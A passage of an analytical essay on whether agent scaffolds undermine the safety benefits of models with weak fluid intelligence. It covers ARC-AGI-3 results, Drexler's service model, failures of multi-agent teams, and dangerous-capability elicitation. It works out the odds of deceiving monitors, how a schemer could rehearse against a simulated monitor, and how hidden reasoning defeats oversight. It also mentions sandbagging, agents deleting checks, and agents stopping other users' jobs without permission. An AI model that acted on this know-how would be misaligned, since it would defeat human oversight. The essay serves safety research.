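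Memories also pile up. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an early agent that kept its memory as prose and had to compress 2,416 entries into 106. Its successors mostly keep their memory as scripts, which the agent can run against the log to check whether they are still right. In Karten and colleagues' Pokémon runs, most of the skills the agent wrote never ran, and most memories went unread.

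Handing a finished scaffold to a new run has mixed effects. According to the main text of Karten and colleagues' paper, agents playing Pokémon Red that inherited a scaffold and kept refining it beat those starting from scratch at every milestone. But according to the appendix, they fell behind and eventually did worse than the bare scaffold. The appendix explanation is that the agents abandoned the subagents they had inherited. They made few calls to subagents, only 6.4% of which went to the inherited ones, and the new ones hadn't been through the same repairs. I consider the benefit for Red unproven.

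Moving a scaffold to another model can also fail. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Gemini's starting score was 68.41 with a scaffold evolved using Claude Opus, compared with 73.89 with the original scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine's tools had transferred well, perhaps because a better file editor helps almost any model, whereas instructions that correct one model's habits may hinder another. The paper proposes passing on a record of the improvement process along with the scaffold, so that the next model has guidance on what to reuse and what to revise.

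Learning something new can also make a system worse at what it learned before. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) argues that most systems only check whether an update helps with the current task, and that they should also check whether the agent can still do what it could before. Programmers have long done this with their code by running all the old tests after each change.

### Whose intelligence is it now?

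Self-built scaffolds weaken the objection that the designers supply the intelligence. Astra wrote a patrol solver without being told to, and the Darwin Gödel Machine built its own better file editor. But people wrote the outer program that picks the Darwin Gödel Machine's parents, and they chose the benchmark that decides which changes survive. In Continual Harness, the designers decided what the Refiner could edit and when it would run. They also made three changes to the scaffold before the ARC-AGI-3 test, including adding the confidence ratings and an extra round of refinement after each completed level.

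The model can also take over some of this work. *Harness as a Language* (2026) compares ACE, a loop that people designed to improve an agent's prompt after every task, with a general framework in which the model is simply prompted to keep improving. In the general framework, the model organised the work itself and sent batches of tasks to subagents. The comparison describes how the systems behaved, so it is evidence that a model can set up its own learning procedure, but not that this procedure is better than ACE.

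A subtler version of the objection is that the intelligence might still be human, but arrive through the training data instead of the scaffold. Making several attempts and letting a judge choose is a standard technique, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data surely included descriptions of it. Algorithms textbooks also cover route-finding in a maze. I don't find this objection very persuasive, because human engineers learn these methods from books too. What matters is who works out which method the situation calls for, and in tu93 that was Astra.

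A full library of saved lessons doesn't show whether a model has fluid intelligence. Under Chollet's formula, a lesson saved from one task counts as a prior in the next, so a system can become more skilled without becoming more intelligent. To become more intelligent, it would have to learn unfamiliar things from less experience than before. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores don't measure this, because they count repaired bugs and completed programs.

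Astra's tools are better evidence. Its training supplied the search algorithms, but not the rules for guards and patrols in a game it had never played. Astra had to infer those rules from its moves and then write a program that fitted them. PRO-LONG stored the log and ran the code but inferred nothing, so a good part of the fluid ability was in the model.

Weak models also struggle to build and maintain their own scaffolds. Gemini Flash-Lite reached 20% of the Emerald milestones with the bare scaffold, but 3–13% when it had to maintain its own. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports that GPT-5-Nano did 68% worse when it tried to build its own tools. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a small model needs a separate coding model to improve its scaffold. If self-revision could create adaptability in a model that has none, the weakest models should have had the most to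 gain.

It isn't clear which ability a model needs, though. *Harness Self-Evolution* summarises a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues, who found that writing good updates to a scaffold and benefiting from them are separate abilities. Neither reliably correlates with the other, or with how well the model solves tasks without them. A model's ordinary test scores are therefore a poor guide to what it could build for itself or for another model.

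## If the whole adapts, do the safety advantages of unadaptable parts survive?

The hope that weak fluid intelligence makes AI safer, at least while it lasts, rests on a short argument:

1. Scheming and other dangerous conduct require good reasoning in new situations.
2. The model reasons poorly in new situations.
3. The model is therefore less dangerous than its skills suggest.

An AI schemes if it hides its aims from the people overseeing it and behaves well until it expects to get away with behaving badly. To do this, it has to work out whether anyone is watching, what they can see, and when a move against them would succeed. Safeguards differ between companies and keep changing, so the training data can't contain ready answers to these questions. A system that can only apply skills it has already learned would presumably make mistakes that people could catch.

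Premise 1 fits some kinds of dangerous conduct better than others. A single lie takes little insight, and a model has read about many con artists and spies, so it may have plenty of crystallized skill at lying. The premise better fits a scheme that has to survive months of unfamiliar safeguards.

Premise 2 is about the model, but people give their work, passwords and money to the whole system. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99% or more in two other scaffolds, so the premise can hold for a model but not for a system built from it. How much this weakens the argument depends on the risk, because a loop can replace insight much better for some purposes than for others.

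### Misuse and persistence

Someone who misuses an AI supplies the goal and often some of the judgment, so the system only has to find a method that works. Search can do that if the chance of success isn't too close to zero, a verifier can recognise success, attempts take few resources and failures are survivable. Breaking into computers often meets all four conditions, since an attacker can see whether an attempt worked and can practise on a private copy of the software. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws much more often than single agents did. Other researchers have shown that people can misuse combinations of models that are each safe on their own.

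Fraud meets the conditions differently, because the fraudster can try many victims instead of many methods. If a clumsy message fools one person in a thousand, sending it to 10,000 people finds about ten victims, and the 9,990 failures do the fraudster almost no harm. A loop adds much less when each test takes weeks in a laboratory and a failure could injure the person running it.

Pursuing a goal for a long time needs even less insight. A scaffold can keep the goal in a file, show it to the model at every step and start another attempt after each failure. The Pokémon agent showed persistence without insight when it sent the same useless request 842 times. A scaffold preserves a badly worded goal just as well as a good one, so an agent told to "make all the checks pass" may keep trying until it thinks of deleting the checks.

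*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions two incidents in which multi-agent systems caused serious harm. One involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and in the other a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a public wiki. The agents' shared goal of solving a security task did not prevent the misbehaviour. A model's weakness therefore gives little protection against misuse or persistence once the model runs in a loop.

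### Trial and error under observation

Deception is harder to learn by trial and error because people may notice the early failures. Suppose that each attempt to deceive the overseers has a 10% chance of success, that they notice half of the failures, and that they shut the system down the first time they notice one. The chance that the system succeeds before they catch it is:

> 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 18%

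If they notice only one failure in 20, the chance rises to 69%. The model is equally inept in both cases, so safety depends on the quality of the monitoring as well as the model's lack of insight. It also depends on someone acting on what the monitoring finds.

A deceptive system also gets poor feedback. In an ARC game, every move produces a visible result, but an overseer who catches an AI in a lie may say nothing and start watching more closely, so the system can't tell whether the lie worked. Deception therefore often lacks two of the conditions for search, a verifier and survivable failures.

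Rehearsal could restore both. A system with a good simulation of its overseers could fail in the simulation as often as necessary, then try only the plans that worked there. Suppose 1 plan in 100 would work in reality, and every such plan succeeds in the simulation, but so do 5% of the others. A plan that succeeds in the simulation then has a 17% chance of working in reality, instead of 1%. If only 0.1% of the bad plans succeed in the simulation, the chance is 91%.

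Scaffolded agents already build simulations this accurate for ARC-AGI-3 games, but those games are deterministic and show the player what happened. Human overseers are far harder to simulate. An automated monitor might be easier because it is often a language model, and a schemer with access to a similar model could practise on that one. Rehearsal takes computation and would normally leave traces in the scaffold's logs, but those traces help only if people can read them.

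The game experiments provide little direct evidence about any of this. ARC Prize reports no sign that GPT-6 Astra tried to break out of the sandbox where it ran its own code, but it had little reason to in these games. Weak fluid intelligence probably offers some protection against scheming, more than it offers against misuse. How much protection it offers depends on what the system can practise on and what its overseers can see.

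### A network of services

Before the rise of language models, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a system can be generally capable without being one dangerous agent. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which one service translates, another plans routes, and others develop new services when somebody needs them. Together the services could eventually do any task at a superhuman level, while each would work on a limited job and stop when that job is done.

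Drexler disputed the assumption that any system of highly capable agents must itself behave like a single agent with one overriding goal. Economists show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising some score, called a utility function. Drexler accepted that each service may fit this description, but fitting it means very little, because a translation program can do so without having any goal beyond translating the current sentence.

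The scores of many agents also don't add up to one score for the group. There is no standard method for combining them, and game theory shows that rational agents can end up with a result that all of them like less than some available alternative. A client can also ask one service for a plan and a rival service to find flaws in that plan, which would make no sense if the two were one agent. Drexler adds that services needn't be able to collude, because a fixed function can't negotiate or adjust its behaviour to suit a partner.

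He also relied on controls at the boundaries between services. A component can't use or pass on information it never received, even if nobody understands how the component works. Because a computer's memory is separate from its processing, a service can perform a task without accumulating experience from it.

Today's scaffolds lack several of these protections. The same general model often fills every role, and it can negotiate. Notes and skill libraries are designed to accumulate experience. Drexler acknowledged that a network of services would not be safe by definition. He wrote that people could combine services into a unified agent, and that the unintended emergence of harmful agent-like behaviour "must be a real concern".

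His critics doubted the proposal could be both safe and competitive. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Other readers asked what would stop someone from using the services to build a dangerous agent as soon as they could.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* makes a more practical criticism. Drexler's report had suggested that developers would train a separate model for each task, and it overlooked foundation models, which learn broad skills first and then adapt to many tasks. Drexler accepts much of this in his own reassessment, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He concedes that general agents look easier to build than he had thought, and that language models could readily act out the worst kinds of agent behaviour because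 they can imitate so many characters. He still saw no persuasive reason to prefer a single powerful agent, since a general model can fill many limited roles. More recently, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he cited the dominance of systems with many components in support of his view.

### Why tools turn into agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, explains why people keep giving such systems more freedom. A tool AI calculates the best action and shows it to a person, as a map app does with a route, while an agent AI carries the action out. It seems that a developer could keep a system safer by not letting it act.

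Branwen gives two reasons to expect people to turn it on. The first is speed. If human approval takes up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace, and waiting for the human becomes a greater disadvantage as the AI improves. The second is that human involvement can make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the humans at first contributed a lot. From around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

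The other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to examine, how long to think, when to consult a database and which experiment to run next. It can also decline to act, so in principle it can do everything a tool can do and more. *Tools want to become agents* adds that when someone asks a planning tool for the best plan, the answer may be to let the tool carry out the plan.

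The ARC-AGI-3 games support the point about intelligence, since an agent in them can test its guesses by choosing its next move. A scaffold also provides most of what Branwen lists, including external memory, software and control over the amount of computation.

But the argument shows only that acting is useful, not that a system which acts will seek power or pursue a goal that nobody gave it. A coding agent that fixes a bug, runs the checks and stops is both an agent in Branwen's sense and a service in Drexler's. Branwen was right about what people would buy. Drexler's proposal remains a way to limit such systems, but somebody has to choose the limits and keep them in place when a competitor drops them.

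### General ability without a general agent

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider what happens if nobody is in charge of the combined system. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task that people routinely perform, and argue that it might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has general ability on its own.

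In one example, several agents produce a financial report together. One searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs code to find trends. A coordinating agent divides up the work and writes the summary. Scaffolds help create this division of labour, because a scaffold that contains one field's working methods makes an agent better in that field and possibly worse in others. Shared communication protocols let agents find each other and trade skills. People can also be part of such a system, doing narrow jobs while the system sets its own objectives.

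The danger is that a network of agents from many companies could gain new abilities without anyone noticing. A company can test a new model before releasing it, but the network is never released, so there is no obvious time to test it. Its abilities might grow gradually, or jump when someone introduces software that is better at assigning tasks to agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do and looking for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily.

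The financial report is a weaker example than it was in 2025, because a single coding agent can now do all four jobs. Larger tasks still benefit from using many agents. Paliskara and colleagues note that OpenAI used a large number of agents working together to produce its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a network doesn't automatically have abilities that its members lack. They also cite studies in which a single agent often matched a team of identical ones, and in which coordination lowered accuracy on tasks that had to be done step by step.

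As a safeguard, Tomašev and colleagues propose controlled markets in which agents trade services. These markets would be separate from the open internet and from real financial systems, and people would approve any output before it affected the outside world. They add three more layers: safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They expect no single layer to be enough and rely on the layers failing in different ways.

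That last condition is hard to meet when many agents are copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same mistake at the same time. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows this in groups of nine agents that had to split their requests between two services. A group completed all eight available jobs if at least six agents chose the first service and at least two chose the second. Groups did better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. In two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both cases, but agents with the same number tended to choose the same service at once and overcrowd it. Copies that make up a safety layer could fail together in the same way.

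### Plans that people can read

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that a scaffold makes a model safer. Their "language agent" keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as English sentences in files, and a language model reads them to decide what to do. In an early experiment with such agents in a simulated town, one named Sam Moore started the day intending to run in a local election, and by evening everyone in town was discussing his chances.

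Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see three safety advantages. First, goals are easier to specify in English than in mathematics. Researchers once rewarded a robot for raising the underside of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it flipped the red brick over instead. An agent that understands the sentence "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" wouldn't make that mistake. Second, such an agent can tell means from ends, so it has no reason to keep collecting keys once every chest is open. Third, anyone can open the agent's files and read its plan.

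They illustrate the possible benefit with an existing estimate that AGI, if developed, has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe through loss of human control. The 10% is the product of four probabilities:

> 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.1

The risk estimate multiplies four probabilities: that safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, that some systems then seek power, that they permanently disempower humanity, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. If language agents cut the first and third by a factor of ten and halve the second, the estimated risk is 0.05%. If they halve the first and third and cut the second by a quarter, it is 1.9%. Because moderate reductions multiply into a large one, the calculation is no stronger than the reasons for each reduction.

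Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the safest path to AGI may be to give agents better memory and tools while leaving the reasoning model at about the level of GPT-4. Developers would then be deliberately building an adaptable system around a limited model. That system would probably be much less capable than one with a stronger model, because weak models struggle to maintain their own scaffolds. In practice, developers have improved models and scaffolds together.

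The paper also considers a model that secretly has its own goals. The authors argue that such a model would not know that its answers were steering an agent. They add that because its weights stay fixed, it could pursue a long plan only by writing to the agent's memory, where the plan "would not be secret".

The first part of that reply no longer holds. In one of Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, for example, the prompt tells each model that it is operating "inside pi, a coding agent harness" and lists its tools. Developers also train models to work in such scaffolds and reward them for results, so a badly chosen reward can still shape the model even if its instructions are in clear English.

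The second part depends on what the scaffold stores. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a scaffold that kept only its visible notes, and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize could not see. The less readable version was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000 for the best run. On games that both versions solved, it worked 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. A customer who cares only about results would choose the less readable version.

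This doesn't prove that hidden thoughts caused the higher score, since the less readable version also had a large advantage with reasoning turned off. Readable records can also work very well. Some of the scaffolds that completed every public game kept a full log of moves and results that anyone could inspect. But a log of moves shows only what an agent did, and someone looking for a hidden plan needs to know why the agent did it.

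Even visible notes can be hard to read. One of Astra's begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which gives the level and the rotation of a mechanism. ARC Prize could decode this with the help of a replay, but a person who had to approve thousands of such notes in an hour could not, although another model might. Programs are easier to check, because an inspector can run an agent's simulation and see whether the agent's moves follow from it. If they often don't, something outside the program is guiding the agent.

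Written reasoning can also be incomplete. In a 2023 experiment, a hint in the prompt swayed models' answers, but the reasons the models gave never mentioned it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are not strongly moved by this result, partly because the experimenters biased the prompts on purpose. They also propose using an older, weaker model to grade each plan for danger, which would catch a dangerous plan only if it was written down.

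Drexler's approach to inspection avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't require anyone to read the reasoning. He suggests watching which services a system calls on. An inspector would expect a system that organises food production to use services for preparing and delivering food, so a request for something unrelated would stand out. The method works best when each service has a narrow purpose. A coding agent does most of its work through a single command line, so an inspector would learn almost nothing from a record that it used the command line.

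Finally, an agent that reliably follows instructions will also follow a criminal's. Another philosopher raised this objection, and Kirk-Giannini replied that the original claim was only about humans losing control of AI. That is a fair defence of the claim, but it does not address the scaffold's contribution to misuse.

### When safe agents make an unsafe team

The danger discussed so far comes from a system that is cleverer than its parts. But two groups of researchers found that capable, well-behaved agents did worse together than one of them would have done alone.

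Srinivasan and colleagues asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The researchers told the models to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. These goals conflict by design. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445.

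In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager split it into eight parts for eight coding agents, all using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

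A second task gave a different ranking. The agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation, but the most popular articles were mostly false. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. So a model's behaviour when working alone didn't predict how a team of its copies would behave, and neither did the team's behaviour on another task.

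The researchers explain the sepsis result mainly by diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. Team members often finished their own part without running the complete program on real data. When they did see that it was missing patients, they were less likely than an agent working alone to fix it. Across models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points higher after the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The explanation worked less well for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

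This is a problem for the idea that narrow roles are safe. Each coder kept to a limited task, much as Drexler recommends, and that is why no agent took care of the patients. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent the authority to change any part of the program to meet them, but this still left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short on the recommender.

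The study was limited to Claude models, including the one that classified the agents' behaviour from their transcripts. The agents' two goals were also incompatible, so a team could improve safety only by doing worse on cost, and a low safety score means that it favoured cost over patients.

In that experiment, all the agents worked for the same client. Paliskara and colleagues gave each user a separate agent and made the users share something scarce. The study covers 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a queue for releasing software, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. It compares these teams with a single agent that served everyone. The Claude results for the first three settings, with messages allowed between agents, were:

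| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient was seen in time and the patient who gave up the slot was also rebooked. In the fourth setting, a single agent serving all users fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

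The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. The GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a developer who looked only at the total score would have rewarded the interference.

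At the clinic, the agents often had the facts and didn't use them. In 80% of the cases where a patient's information had arrived over several calls and the Opus 5 team failed to book the patient in time, at least one agent had all the relevant information by the end. With group orders, the problem was timing. Almost every request reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of the runs, that agent placed the order before reading the message.

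None of these failures required insight or bad intentions. They also show that a system can do harm through a gap between its parts even when every part behaves acceptably, a possibility that the three-step argument about scheming leaves out.

Agents that coordinate this badly would also struggle to carry out a harmful scheme together, but simple fixes improved their coordination. Three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 team at the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent. For group orders, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages led 73% of the previously failed Opus 5 runs to succeed, compared with 46% when they were simply rerun. Anyone who wants a useful team has a reason to add such fixes, which would also make a harmful group more effective.

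## Can a model be tested for danger apart from its scaffold?

Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities shortly before they release it. They put the model in one scaffold, give it a fixed number of tokens and count the tasks it completes. After release, anyone with access can connect the same model to a better memory, more tools or a longer loop without retraining it. The test score may then describe a system that is no longer in use.

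The error can be large. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13% to 99%. If the tasks had been break-ins, the lower score would have been falsely reassuring.

### Gaps and overhangs

*Elicitation* is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. An *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test brought out of a model and what a skilled user could. An *overhang* is ability that a model has but nobody has brought out yet.

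Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks in the developer's test, but 60% with a scaffold that a hobbyist has already built. The elicitation gap is 40 points, and the developer could close it by using the hobbyist's scaffold. If someone later invents a scaffold that lets the unchanged model solve 80%, there was also an overhang of 20 points. Nobody could have measured the overhang in advance, because the scaffold needed to measure it didn't exist yet.

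Some scaffolds remove a handicap while others add an ability, though both terms suggest that the ability was already in the model. The difference affects what a developer can do about the danger. A developer can refuse to connect its model to laboratory equipment, but it can hardly stop a customer from saving the model's answers in a file and feeding them back to the model.

### Scaffolds as a substitute for training

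Ten extra points on a mathematics test may not be worth the same as ten on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*:

> compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computation used to train the original model. Researchers add a technique, such as a tool or a scaffold, to the model and measure how well it performs. They then estimate C′, the computation needed to train a model that performs equally well without the technique.

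One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters whose developers trained it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing Toolformer's training computation more than 20-fold. Training it to use the tools took only about 0.1% as much computation as its original training.

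Toolformer's weights changed a little, so it isn't a pure case of scaffolding. An agent called LATS is closer, because it needed no extra training. It searches through possible solutions, which raised the score on a set of short programming exercises by more than 10 points but took about 80 times as much computation per answer.

If an ordinary answer costs five cents, the agent's answer costs four dollars. That difference would matter a great deal to a company with millions of customers, but much less to someone who needs a single working attack. A test that uses the settings of an affordable product can therefore miss what a criminal could get from the model by spending more.

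Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and were not highly confident in any single estimate. The gains also depend heavily on the task. One way of training models on human instructions and preferences produced a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions and none at all on many other language tests. A developer could not use a general figure for "the effect of scaffolding" to work out how much a particular danger might grow.

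The 2023 figures are also outdated for current models. Prompting a model to think step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many tests, but reasoning models now do this without being prompted. Multiplying a new model's training compute by that gain would count the same improvement twice.

### Claude Code against a simple loop

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR uses two general scaffolds for most of these tests. Some readers suspected that this underrated the models, because companies had put far more work into coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

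In February, METR (2026) compared its usual scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Codex and Claude Code. ReAct, the simpler of METR's two, lets the model take an action, shows it the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the best-rated one. Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files, while Claude Code can also start helper agents to search the code or plan. Both come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep a to-do list.

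| Model | METR's scaffold | Company's scaffold | Company's scaffold ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

The last column comes from bootstrapping, which draws many random samples from the results and recalculates the time horizons for each. The comparison was a tie for Opus 4.5 and favored METR's own scaffold for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 difference was not statistically significant.

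METR looked for reasons the companies' scaffolds might have done badly. It corrected answers that the scoring code had rejected for containing stray spaces or line breaks. It also raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million in case the scaffold needed more, but this barely changed the preliminary result.

Some of the failures involved features that help ordinary customers. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work, although there was no user to accept. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, concluded at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects the model was reluctant to uncheck items it had already ticked off. In another task, which allowed only a few queries to a function, Opus 4.5 used most of them in a script that didn't print the answers.

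METR concluded that the choice of scaffold made no huge difference for these two models and probably doesn't for other recent ones. A moderate difference is still possible. METR considered its versions of Claude Code and Codex unpolished, and the specialized GPT-5-Codex model might have been better at using Codex. Newer models have also replaced both models in the comparison. Still, this test would have detected an advantage from the commercial scaffolds close to the one that a better harness gave GPT-5.6 Sol in the games.

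### Why one test moves and another doesn't

These results are compatible because the baselines differ. ReAct already lets a model act, see the results and keep a record of what it has done, which is what most programming tasks require. ARC Prize's July harness erased the model's reasoning after every move. A new scaffold can change a score a lot if it fixes a defect that serious, but may change it very little if the old one was already adequate. Rodionov's comparison of four coding agents fits this pattern, because the choice of agent affected scores much less than the choice between the two models he ran in them.

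Training also affects how much the scaffold matters. Developers train models to write code in loops like these, so a current model can run the tests after an edit without being told to. On a less familiar kind of task, the instructions and tools may have to supply more of the method. A tester who finds that the scaffold hardly affects a model's programming therefore can't assume the same about planning a laboratory experiment.

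Another explanation METR gives for its result is that its agents worked alone, whereas people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex. The features that make a scaffold good for a customer may be useless when the customer is absent. An automated test could also underestimate the danger of misuse, because a criminal who watches the agent and corrects it may get much further than the agent would alone.

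The number of attempts also matters. If a model has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, a test of five independent attempts will include a success only 4.9% of the time. Someone who can try 100 times and recognise success has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets special obligations for providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The most detailed guidance on meeting them is the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission says this chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

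The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's section on elicitation. Companies that sign the code must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". Their tests should match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the companies expect customers to use it. The listed methods include adjusting the scaffold, tools, prompts and amount of computation, and training the model further.

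The two setups a test has to match can be very different. A company might expect customers to use its model as an office assistant with a calendar and a search tool, while a criminal gang runs 500 copies with access to a command line. A test that matches only the office assistant would miss what the gang could do with the model. The standard also changes over time, because a scaffold that was state of the art when the company ran the test may be ordinary six months later.

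The code also tells companies to guard against deception by the model during a test. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the scaffold got in the way, or that the model underperformed on purpose. Better tools fix only the problem with the scaffold. A model that underperforms on purpose could do that in any scaffold.

The institute also compared the practices of eight companies. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found that Anthropic used flexible token limits in hacking tests and reported the results of five attempts per task in some tests on biological and other weapons. Five attempts are better than one, but they may not show what a patient user could achieve with 100.

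CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The chapter is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The obligations took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to demand information, gain access to models or order recalls was due to follow a year later.

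Better elicitation is of limited use if a worrying result doesn't oblige anyone to act, and whether it does also depends on companies' own frameworks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms in which the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic's latest framework drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show that the risks are under control. Dario Amodei, the company's head, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

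### A low risk that depends on limited ability

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much can depend on elicitation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". The report's argument for that rating starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but its listed limitations include that "models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

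Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

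A risk rating applies to a whole system, even when people state it about a model. Suppose the rating is low because an agent loses track of a complicated plan after two days. With the same weights, a scaffold that keeps a complete, searchable log might extend that to two weeks, and the low rating would no longer be justified. A model that reliably refused to take part in harmful plans would give more lasting protection, although even well-behaved agents can cause harm when they work together.

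The reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had to rely on Anthropic's account of what its models could do, which depended on the company's own elicitation. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions.

A second review two weeks later was based on much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a large amount of private data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different dangers and don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that the models' limited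 ability may not justify a low risk rating for much longer.

### Leaving a safety margin

Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which a developer introduces protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. For example, if a model becomes dangerous when it can do 50% of a set of tasks, the developer might act at 30%. The 20-point gap allows for better scaffolds that could raise the model's performance after the test.

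A margin can also be a forecast. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR extended the trend in time horizons six months ahead, assuming an aggressive rate of improvement, and judged that further development would still pose a low risk for the dangers it studied. METR could not rule out a sudden break in the trend, and part of the margin depended on what OpenAI had told it about elicitation.

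With a safety margin, developers will restrict some models that would have been harmless, or delay their release. The harder problem is choosing the size of the margin. METR's comparison of coding agents suggests that a small one might be enough for ordinary software tasks. But better scaffolds raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the games by about 86 points. Subtracting a margin that large from the 50% line would put it below zero, so every model would need protections. A margin that is sensible in one field may be useless in another, so developers need experiments in each field to know whether a margin would work there.

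### Testing again

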